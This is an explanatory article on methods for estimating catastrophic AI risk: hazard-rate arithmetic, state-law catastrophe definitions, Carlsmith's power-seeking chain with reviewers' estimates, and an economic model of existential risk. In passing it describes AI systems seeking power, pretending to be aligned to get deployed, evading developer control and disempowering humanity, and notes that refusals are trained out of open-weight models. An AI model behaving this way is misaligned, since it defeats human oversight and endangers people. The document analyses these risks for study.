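# Frameworks for estimating catastrophic risk as AI systems become more capable

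## Capability, hazard and risk: the terms and the basic arithmetic

Frameworks for estimating catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence are methods for judging how the chance of very large harm changes as AI systems become able to do more. Some produce a probability, while others produce a rule for when a company must add protections or a date by which some ability should exist. Part of the demand for these frameworks comes from governments. The European Union's AI Act, California's law on advanced AI and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit all recommend that developers of the most advanced ("frontier") systems assess large-scale risks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these texts mostly do not specify a method. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and the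 field has no consensus on what they are.

An older model for this kind of work comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities through a logical tree into a figure for the whole accident. Jackson and colleagues take the study as an inspiration but warn that its method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system fails before it fails. That assumption is fair for a reactor, which has known parts and a known range of operation, but it fits badly for a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, the kind behind today's chatbots), which people set to open-ended tasks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues add in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that training fits a model's internal structure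 to data, so its developers have no blueprint for predicting its behaviour. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on judgement much more than reactor estimates do.

### One model, released in two ways

Suppose a developer trains a model that can coach a person with modest laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The developer can sell access through a service it runs and monitors. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it.

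Capability means what an AI system can do if someone directs it to, whether or not anyone ever does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions. By this definition, the guarded service and the open-weight release have the same capability on the day of release, because their weights are identical. A test establishes only the minimum a model can do, since a better prompt or better tools may bring out more. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, warns that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability.

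Propensity is how likely a system is to use a capability harmfully without being told to. It matters little in the virus example, where the bad intent is the user's, but a great deal for an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself and could break into a server that nobody asked it to touch. According to the Singapore agenda, a capability test identifies a possible danger, but judging the likelihood of harm also requires a separate test of propensity.

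A hazard is a source of possible harm. Here it is the virus-coaching model itself, once it exists in a form that somebody can run. A capability level is a reading on a scale, and it stays in the developer's records even if the developer deletes the model and so removes the hazard. A hazard also doesn't require high capability. Jackson and colleagues describe a method of AI risk assessment that looks for hazards arising from incompetence as well as from competence. A model can be dangerous, for example, because it runs a chemical plant badly.

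Risk is the probability and severity of a harm over a stated period. Touzet and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The threat model covers the first of these. It is a stated causal path from a hazard to a harm, naming the actor, the steps and the target. For the virus, a threat model might name a small group with one trained biologist as the actor, list the steps from getting hold of the model to releasing the agent, and name the people of a particular city as the target. Touzet and colleagues use the term mostly for paths with an adversary who means harm, while Jackson and colleagues also apply it to cases where people lose control of an AI system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that AI papers often use "hazard",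 "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the terms had different meanings in the fields that coined them.

A capability causes harm only if several other conditions are met. Someone must want to cause the harm, or the system itself must have a propensity to cause it. Malicious actors also need access to the model, and enough skill and money for the steps it cannot do for them. Safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the chance that a capability leads to harm, must fail. Society must also be exposed. For example, a city with good disease surveillance and a stock of vaccines would lose fewer people to a given virus than a city without them. Capability scores don't measure any of these conditions. Touzet and colleagues call such scores "input parameters to a risk model, not the output".

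How a developer releases a model mainly changes access and safeguards. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says a developer that controls every point of access can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep asking about biohazards. He thinks these measures together, done well, are very secure, though not perfect. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away for a few thousand dollars at most, and Casper counts some 15,000 such "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data, which lowers the capability itself, so downloaded copies have the lower capability too.

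Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make and release the virus. Each has one chance in 1,000 of success without any model, and one in 100 with the model's full help. Uplift is how much an AI system raises an actor's chance of success, or the number of attempts, over what was possible without it. Here, full help raises the chance of success tenfold. The guarded service stops 95 percent of groups from getting help, and those groups continue without it. A group's chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.00145. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is about 1.4 percent, compared with 1.0 percent without the model. With open weights, every group gets full help, and the chance is about 9.6 percent.

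The same capability level therefore leads to two very different risks. The risk from a closed model also depends on its safeguards. If they stopped only half of the groups, the yearly chance would be 5.4 percent, about halfway between the well-guarded service and the open weights. Casper gives no numbers, but he likewise expects most of the serious threats to come from open-weight models and from closed models with poor safeguards.

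*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate variables for capability, autonomy, external access, persistence, strategic competence and the weakness of safeguards and governance. It assigns no probabilities to them. It also cautions that scoring each variable from 0 to 1 would be only schematic, because nothing establishes how much weight each deserves or whether one can compensate for another. This is a reason to be wary of multiplying the six scores together.

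### From a yearly rate to a total

The figures of 1.4 and 9.6 percent are hazard rates. A hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. (The phrase comes from statistics, and "hazard" in it has nothing to do with hazard as a source of harm.) To get from yearly rates to the probability of at least one catastrophe over a longer stretch, multiply together the chances of getting through each year and subtract the result from one:

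P = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on up to year n.

If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one is 98 percent for a single year and 0.98^25, or about 60 percent, for 25 years. The chance of catastrophe over the 25 years is therefore about 40 percent. Adding up the yearly rates would give 50 percent, which is too high because each later year's 2 percent applies only to the cases in which the catastrophe has not already happened. After two years, the total is 2 percent plus 2 percent of the remaining 98 percent, which is 3.96 percent rather than 4.

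How the rate changes over time matters as much as where it starts. Each row below begins with a 2 percent chance in the first year.

| Yearly rate | Total after 10 years | Total after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 40% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 12% | 17% |
| Rises by a tenth each year | 28% | 88% |
| Unknown: equally likely to be always 0% or always 4% | 17% | 32% |

A constant annual risk of catastrophe, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough period. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each year, the cumulative probability in this example levels off at about 18 percent. Much of the argument about whether advanced AI is survivable in the long run is in effect about whether the annual risk will stay roughly constant, fall or rise.

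In the last row, someone who considers "no danger" and "4 percent a year" equally likely will estimate a 2 percent risk for the coming year. Their total should be 32 percent, because each year without a catastrophe is some evidence for "no danger" and so lowers the rate they should use for the next year. Putting 2 percent into the formula for every year is an easy mistake, and gives 40 percent. The formula holds in every row, provided that each year's rate is the rate given survival up to that year.

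### How large a harm counts

A probability of catastrophe also depends on what its author counts as one, and here the differences are enormous. At the low end are recent American state laws. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a definition in two parts, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, gives in full. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property damage or losses above one billion dollars. And in that incident the model must do one of the following:

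- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Fifty-one serious injuries meet the definition's threshold for harm, even with no deaths. The definition excludes a thousand separate incidents with one victim each. It also excludes an accident that causes two billion dollars in damage if the system is closely supervised and takes none of the listed routes to harm. The act leaves out risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere, which is a rough test of uplift. The virus-coaching model could meet the definition under either form of release, because the act covers development, storage, use and deployment.

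New York and Illinois have closely followed California's definition. The bill amending the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures and routes, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the "more than fifty people" wording is in the final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. An engrossed draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the definition almost word for word, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the enacted version closely follows the other two states' laws.

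The threshold of 50 people is a convention. New York's original act set it at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier draft of SB 53 with "more than 100". The figure of 50 may spread further. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given members of Congress a draft federal bill with the same 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds.

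These texts specify how severe the harm must be, but none gives a number for how probable a "foreseeable and material" risk must be. They therefore do not set a risk threshold in the strict sense, which is a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given number of deaths.

At the other end, much of the literature is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. With some eight billion people alive, extinction would kill more than a hundred million times as many people as the state laws' 50-person threshold. "Global catastrophe" falls between the two but has no sharp definition, and surveys of forecasters set their own thresholds. Two estimates that use different thresholds can look contradictory and both be right. Over the same period and by the same routes, the chance of passing the 50-person threshold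 can't be lower than the chance of extinction, and it could be much higher.

### Three different questions

Frameworks in this field answer three different questions, and readers often mistake the answer to one for the answer to another. Some frameworks estimate the probability of a catastrophe over a given period. Others set rules for when more caution is due, requiring specific safeguards or an assessment once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A developer can follow such a rule without ever estimating a probability, and crossing the level does not reveal one. A third group forecasts when a capability will arrive, as a date or a spread of dates. These forecasts do not cover whether anyone will misuse the capability or whether the safeguards will hold. A forecast that models will be able to coach virus-making by some year is therefore a forecast of a hazard. Estimating the risk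 also requires accounting for all the differences between the guarded service and the open weights.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates the likelihood of existential catastrophe by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. Economists have modelled danger as a yearly rate that rises with technology and that society can spend some of its wealth to reduce. The developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger new safeguards or a new assessment. OpenAI has also proposed setting limits based on a general measure of capability. In its risk reports, Anthropic tries to judge overall risk starting from what its models can do. Researchers using methods from safety engineering break AI-enabled cyberattacks into steps and quantify the steps. In forecasting surveys, experts say how their estimates of harm depend on what AI can do. Researchers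 also model how fast AI develops and spreads, which affects how long everyone else has to prepare.

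## Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits one route to existential catastrophe, loss of control over AI, into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. In this scenario, people build AI systems that can plan, some of those systems gain power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity never gets it back. The estimate excludes catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI and covers only the period up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether the claims came true.

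### The systems and the six premises

The argument concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the model they plan with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

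Carlsmith calls these APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They don't have to outperform humans at everything. However, a program that designs proteins better than any chemist, but only returns a structure on request, has advanced capability without being an APS system.

Such systems are worrying because power is useful for almost any goal. A planner with a long-term objective will usually do better with more money, more computers and less interference from people, so it has a reason to seek these things even if its designers never intended it to. Carlsmith calls a system misaligned in the relevant sense if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways.

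The table paraphrases the six premises. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | What it claims, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
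| High-impact failures | Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5 percent. Only the premise in the first row is about capability. If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070 and nothing else changed, the total would be 7.9 percent.

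Carlsmith's figure for timelines comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. He assigns 80 percent to the incentives premise because planning and awareness seem useful for many jobs people will want AI to do. The remaining 20 percent mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do those jobs just as well.

He found alignment difficulty much harder to judge. Developers select systems that score well on behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding what the systems aim at, which makes full alignment look very hard. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and test it before release. It might pretend to be aligned to get deployed, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that people will be looking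 out for. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his premises as a set of related claims, adds a relevant precondition that some systems must know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

If alignment is difficult in this way, Carlsmith thinks large failures become fairly likely, because the least cautious developers will deploy doubtful systems and put pressure on the rest to follow. But he expects smaller accidents to give warning first. He also stresses that a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the permanent defeat of humanity, so he assigns disempowerment a probability of 40 percent. He admits he hasn't thought much about the last premise.

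In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note gives no reasons, and Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no revised values for the premises. Carlsmith's later essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives part of an explanation. For years he had accepted the argument intellectually, but his gut feeling was that life would go on as normal, and he had treated that mismatch as evidence against the argument. He later gave the mismatch less weight because he thought gut feelings were bad at anticipating things people know only in the abstract, as when recruits who know that war kills are still shocked by the trenches.

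Raising the timelines premise to 100 percent brings the product only to 7.9 percent, so if the six premises account for the revision, some of the later ones must have gone up too. Raising alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40 to 57 percent each would alone bring the total to 10.4 percent.

### How the total responds to changes

Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. Raising the catastrophe premise from 95 to 100 percent would barely change the total, while raising either of the two premises at 40 percent to 100 percent would multiply it by two and a half.

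| Change to Carlsmith's numbers | New total |
|---|---|
| Timelines to 100% | 7.9% |
| Alignment difficulty to 80% | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment both to 80% | 21% |
| Disempowerment to 5% | 0.6% |
| Timelines to 100%, alignment difficulty to 20% | 4.0% |

When Carlsmith assigned low and high values to all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He says his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he is considering at the time. He offers the numbers mainly so that people can see where they disagree.

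The last row of the table assumes that APS systems certainly become feasible but that alignment is half as likely to be the hard problem Carlsmith describes. Risk falls in this case even though capability rises. Whether real progress follows this pattern depends on how capability affects the other five premises.

Growing capability pushes the timelines premise towards certainty. It probably also strengthens the incentives to build planning systems, if those turn out to be the useful ones, and a more capable system that seeks power can do more damage. The alignment premise could become more or less likely. A more capable system is better at hiding its aims, but developers may also learn to control objectives as they learn to build such systems. The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed the report, suspects that understanding how to build these systems is closely connected to understanding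 how to control their objectives.

Greater capability could also raise or lower the probability of disempowerment. Carlsmith says that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on the system's ability and the strength of the opposition, and future opponents will have AI of their own, including specialised tools and systems that behave as intended. Alarming but containable failures could also lead to recalls, laws and treaties. Those corrections take time, so a given level of capability is more dangerous if the world reaches it quickly. They can also fail if safer systems cost more or perform worse, because careful developers then fall behind. The catastrophe premise hardly depends on capability, since it is mostly an ethical judgement about a future that people no longer control.

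### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers to review the report and supply their own probabilities. Twelve of these reviews are public, and nine of the reviewers gave a number for every premise. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment repeated the exercise with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The "overall" column gives each person's stated total, which may differ from the product of their premise probabilities.

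| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
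| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

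The totals range from about one in five million to about two in three. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who declined to use all six premises, gave a higher estimate of more than 77 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but calls that number much too low.

The totals vary so widely that it is hard to rely on any one of them, but the table shows where the forecasters disagree. Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will be feasible. His total is tiny mainly because of his low estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and replacing both with Carlsmith's 40 percent would raise it to 0.7 percent. The superforecasters' medians are higher than Carlsmith's on each of the first three premises. Multiplying their first four medians gives about a 10 percent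 chance of trillion-dollar damage, compared with Carlsmith's 14 percent. The superforecasters differ from Carlsmith mainly in thinking it very unlikely that such damage would lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters' because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions, and he regards their 40 percent on the catastrophe premise as substantially a matter of ethics. Replacing that 40 percent with his 95 percent raises the product of their medians only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. He also finds it odd that they gave 80 percent to APS systems by 2070 but only 40 percent to artificial general intelligence by then. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, but the gap suggests that small differences in wording affect these forecasts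 a great deal.

### Does splitting the claim lower the answer?

Several reviewers suspected that the method itself produced low numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier called this problem the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent will give at most 53 percent to a conclusion with six premises and 35 percent to one with ten, however strong the evidence. The effect is worst for someone with no idea whether the premises are true. If that means giving each premise 50 percent, six premises give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent, so the total depends on how finely the author divides the argument. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) similarly argues that, in a different layered model of AI risk, the probability of doom for such an indifferent person is higher than it first appears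 because of how the layers relate.

Carlsmith answers the objection in the report by arguing that lumping has its own bias, since a person who estimates the conclusion directly may forget how many things have to happen first. Some events do need many conditions, and a flaw in one method doesn't make another better. As a check, he compressed the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak evidence because he already knew his earlier answer, and he says the exercise probably doesn't do much to remove the bias.

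A better test is to compare people's direct estimates with the products of their answers to the steps. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a modified chain that had no deadline and assumed that general AI gets invented. Their average direct estimate of catastrophe was 23.2 percent, and the product of their average answers to the steps was 18.7 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. The chain lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter, which is small compared with the disagreement between people. The gap was larger for the superforecasters, with a direct figure of 1 percent and a product of 0.2 percent, but the medians for each premise need not multiply to the median overall estimate, because a forecaster near the median on one premise may be far from it on the next. Kokotajlo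 is the clearest individual case, since his six numbers multiply to 44 percent but he put the overall risk at 65 percent.

Part of the gap may come from correlated premises. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid when premises are correlated, but only if people estimate each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true, which they find hard to do.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or careless about AI. In a competent world, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment each have a 20 percent chance of coming true, regardless of the other two. In a careless world, each has an 80 percent chance. Someone who considers the premises separately will give each one 50 percent, and so give all three together 12.5 percent. The actual chance of all three is 26 percent, the average of 0.8 percent in the competent world and 51.2 percent in the careless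 one. A forecaster who conditions properly also gets 26 percent, because each premise that turns out true is evidence that the world is careless. They give the first premise 50 percent, the second 68 percent if the first is true, and the third 76 percent if the first two are true.

Carlsmith at least partly conditions his later probabilities on the earlier premises. He writes that the chance of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once alignment has proved difficult and incentives strong. Kokotajlo and Soares both doubt that the world would respond well to early accidents. That doubt affects several premises at once, so it can greatly raise the overall risk estimate.

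Carlsmith grants the objection about other routes. Even for power-seeking AI before 2070, his product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen with one of the premises false. Somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity despite little incentive, or deploy a misaligned one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The adjusted estimate still excludes misuse and misalignment without power-seeking. Lifland's total rises from 30 percent to between 35 and 40 percent when he counts every existential catastrophe caused by AI.

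Readers easily forget that the product of the six premises' probabilities is not the whole risk. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter complains that 5 percent means being about 95 percent confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seems to them like a lot of confidence. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats the product as the total risk.

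Soares also objects to the direction of the chain. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for catastrophe to happen, but Soares thinks it more natural to list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If someone gives each of six requirements a 50 percent chance, the risk is 1.6 percent when they are requirements for catastrophe and 98.4 percent when they are requirements for survival. Carlsmith's appendix includes a "positive" version of his argument, but it must give the same answer because it only negates his six premises, whereas Soares proposes a different list.

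Which list is better depends on the threat model. If many developers can each build a disastrous system, survival requires that all of them be careful or that someone stop the careless ones. The counterargument is that people have survived earlier dangers by improvising, without meeting any list of safety conditions that someone could have written beforehand.

### From single numbers to distributions

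Carlsmith holds his 40 percent estimate for disempowerment far less firmly than one would hold a 40 percent chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with known contents, but a single number doesn't show this difference. Replacing each number with a spread of possible values can show it. Martin, Chrisman and Englander did this in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, using Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams whose inputs a user can change. Their work is part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risks project, which began by mapping how the disputed questions about AI risk bear on one another and plans to add probabilities to the map.

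For each premise, Martin and colleagues fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers. They then repeatedly drew one value for each premise and multiplied the six, which gave a distribution of totals. Half of these totals are below 1 percent, and about a tenth are above 15 percent. Yet Martin and colleagues give the reviewers' median as 9.15 percent. That figure is probably the product of the median answers to each premise, because multiplying the medians of the published answers gives almost 9 percent, while the median of the twelve stated totals is about 3 percent.

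A chain with two premises shows why the spread matters. Suppose a forecaster would say 50 percent for each, giving a total of 25 percent. On reflection, the forecaster thinks each figure is equally likely to deserve 10 percent or 90 percent. There are four equally likely combinations, and their products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. The mean is still 25 percent, but the median has fallen to 9. A low value for either premise is enough to make the product low, and a high product needs high values for both, so most combinations end up low and a few very high ones hold up the mean. In symbols, for two uncertain quantities x and y,

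E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the mean and cov for the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together. If the quantities vary independently, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product is just the product of the means. When Martin and colleagues took Carlsmith's numbers and widened the spread around them, the median total fell from 5 percent to about 0.75, while the mean hardly moved. (It slipped slightly because they held the median of each premise fixed and not its mean.)

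The mean is the right measure of how likely a catastrophe is. In the two-premise example, the forecaster is in one of four worlds but doesn't know which, so the chance of catastrophe is the average of the chances in the four. Being less sure of the premises does not reduce that chance. If the same two premises were instead requirements for survival, the same spread would raise the median risk from 75 to 91 percent and leave the mean at 75.

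Bates drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, given that general AI is invented, was 1.6 percent, and he argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. He took the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. They replaced the single numbers in a formula for the expected number of civilisations with distributions, and the chance that we are alone went up sharply. Martin and colleagues explain why the result doesn't carry over. The Fermi calculation estimates the probability that the number of civilisations is below one, and a wider spread puts more of the distribution at that low end. Carlsmith's product is already a probability, so the relevant figure is its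 average.

Bates's survey results support the same conclusion. If each step varies independently around the survey's averages, the mean of the products must be 18.7 percent, so 1.6 percent must be a different kind of average. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, commenters argued about one candidate, the geometric mean of odds, which very small probabilities lower much more than they lower the ordinary average. For two equally likely worlds with risks of 0.1 and 50 percent, it gives about 3 percent, while the ordinary average gives about 25 percent. One commenter defended it as a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. Averaging over the worlds one might be living in is a different task, for which the ordinary average gives the chance of catastrophe.

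Bates's claim about the median can still be true. If most of the risk comes from a minority of very dangerous worlds, finding out early whether ours is one of them would be very valuable. He thinks the best early sign would be whether alignment turns out to be easy, and he recommends that funders put more effort into that question and less into predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

Both calculations assume that the steps vary independently, but the reviewers' answers are clearly correlated. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high probabilities for almost every premise, and Garfinkel gave low ones for most. For the nine reviewers who gave a probability for every premise, multiplying the average answers gives 5.6 percent, while averaging each reviewer's own product gives 11.2 percent. Including the covariance that the Analytica model omits therefore doubles the mean in this small group.

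The larger map from the Modelling Transformative AI Risks project can represent such dependence because several branches can share an upstream question. For instance, whether advanced AI behaves like an agent affects whether it would try to redesign itself, which affects how fast its abilities could grow and how much time people would have to respond. The model by Martin and colleagues puts numbers on Carlsmith's single chain and lets users weigh it against broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, but it does not quantify the larger map.

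## Economic models in which danger rises with technology

Carlsmith's chain gives a single probability of catastrophe for the years up to 2070. Economists have instead modeled the yearly probability as a function of how advanced technology is and how much society gives up for safety. This lets them study whether faster progress makes extinction more or less likely.

In an invented example, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent in the first year and doubles every year, reaching 12.8 percent in the eighth. The yearly rates add up to a cumulative hazard H of 0.255, and the continuous version of the earlier formula, 1 − e^(−H), gives a probability of catastrophe of about 22 percent. About half of the cumulative hazard comes from the eighth year, and if the rate doubled again in a ninth, the probability would rise to 40 percent.

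If safety work halves every rate from the fifth year on, the total falls to about 13 percent. Halving the first four rates instead would leave it at almost 22 percent, because so little of the danger comes early. But a single halving only offsets one year of doubling. To hold the rate at its fourth-year level of 0.8 percent, safety work would have to halve it again every year after that, making the total about 5 percent.

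### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equation

Whether safety work will keep pace is the subject of a paper by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was also one of Carlsmith's reviewers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard rate as

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

with these symbols:

- δ is the hazard rate, here the yearly chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe.
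- A is the technology of the whole society, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. It grows at a steady rate.
- x is the fraction of that amount they actually consume, between 0 and 1. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes.
- α is how strongly technology raises the danger. If x stays the same, 1 percent more technology raises the hazard rate by about α percent.
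- β is how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Cutting x by 1 percent lowers the hazard rate by about β percent.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so technology always adds danger if nobody responds. They also assume that β is greater than both α and 1. If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate when people consume everything they can. If they instead keep consuming what they did before, x drops to a half and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves. A society that puts all its new wealth into safety therefore becomes safer. If β were no greater than α, even putting all new wealth into safety would not lower the hazard rate, and only consumption falling towards zero could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

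### Why the danger can rise and then fall

In the model, a planner picks x at every moment to maximise people's expected welfare, giving the future somewhat less weight than the present. Consuming 1 percent more makes people better off now, but raises the hazard rate by about β percent and so puts the whole future at slightly greater risk.

The balance between the two depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to 1/2^γ of what it was, which is half if γ is 1 and a quarter if γ is 2.

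While people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them and the future they could lose is worth less, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. At some point added safety becomes worth more than the consumption given up for it, and from then on the planner cuts x fast enough to lower the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises and later falls as a country develops.

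The hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1. In that case, each further 10 percent gain in consumption is worth less as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off, so the planner keeps pushing the hazard rate towards zero. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls too slowly and the cumulative hazard grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the rate settles at a constant level above zero, which makes eventual catastrophe certain.

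Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with α = 1, β = 2, growth of 2 percent a year and γ = 1.5, which they regard as a central estimate from macroeconomics. The simulation starts in 1949, when the superpowers could first fight a nuclear war. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now, eventually by only 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving from now on is 65 percent. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than technology, so the share of potential consumption that goes to safety approaches 100 percent.

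That 65 percent is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured α or β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose them, together with δ̄, to match an often-cited figure of 0.1 percent a year for today's risk and to make the turning point easy to see on a graph. They do prove more general results in an appendix without assuming this formula, and they cite estimates of the cost-effectiveness of risk reduction to support β being above 1. But this leaves open whether β is greater than α, which the hopeful result depends on.

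Some evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the sharp rise in health care's share of spending and in research on alternative energy. Health care is weak evidence that societies will also spend more to reduce existential risk, though, because much of its benefit goes to the patient, while a safeguard against extinction protects everyone whether or not they paid.

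### Staying at a level and stepping to the next

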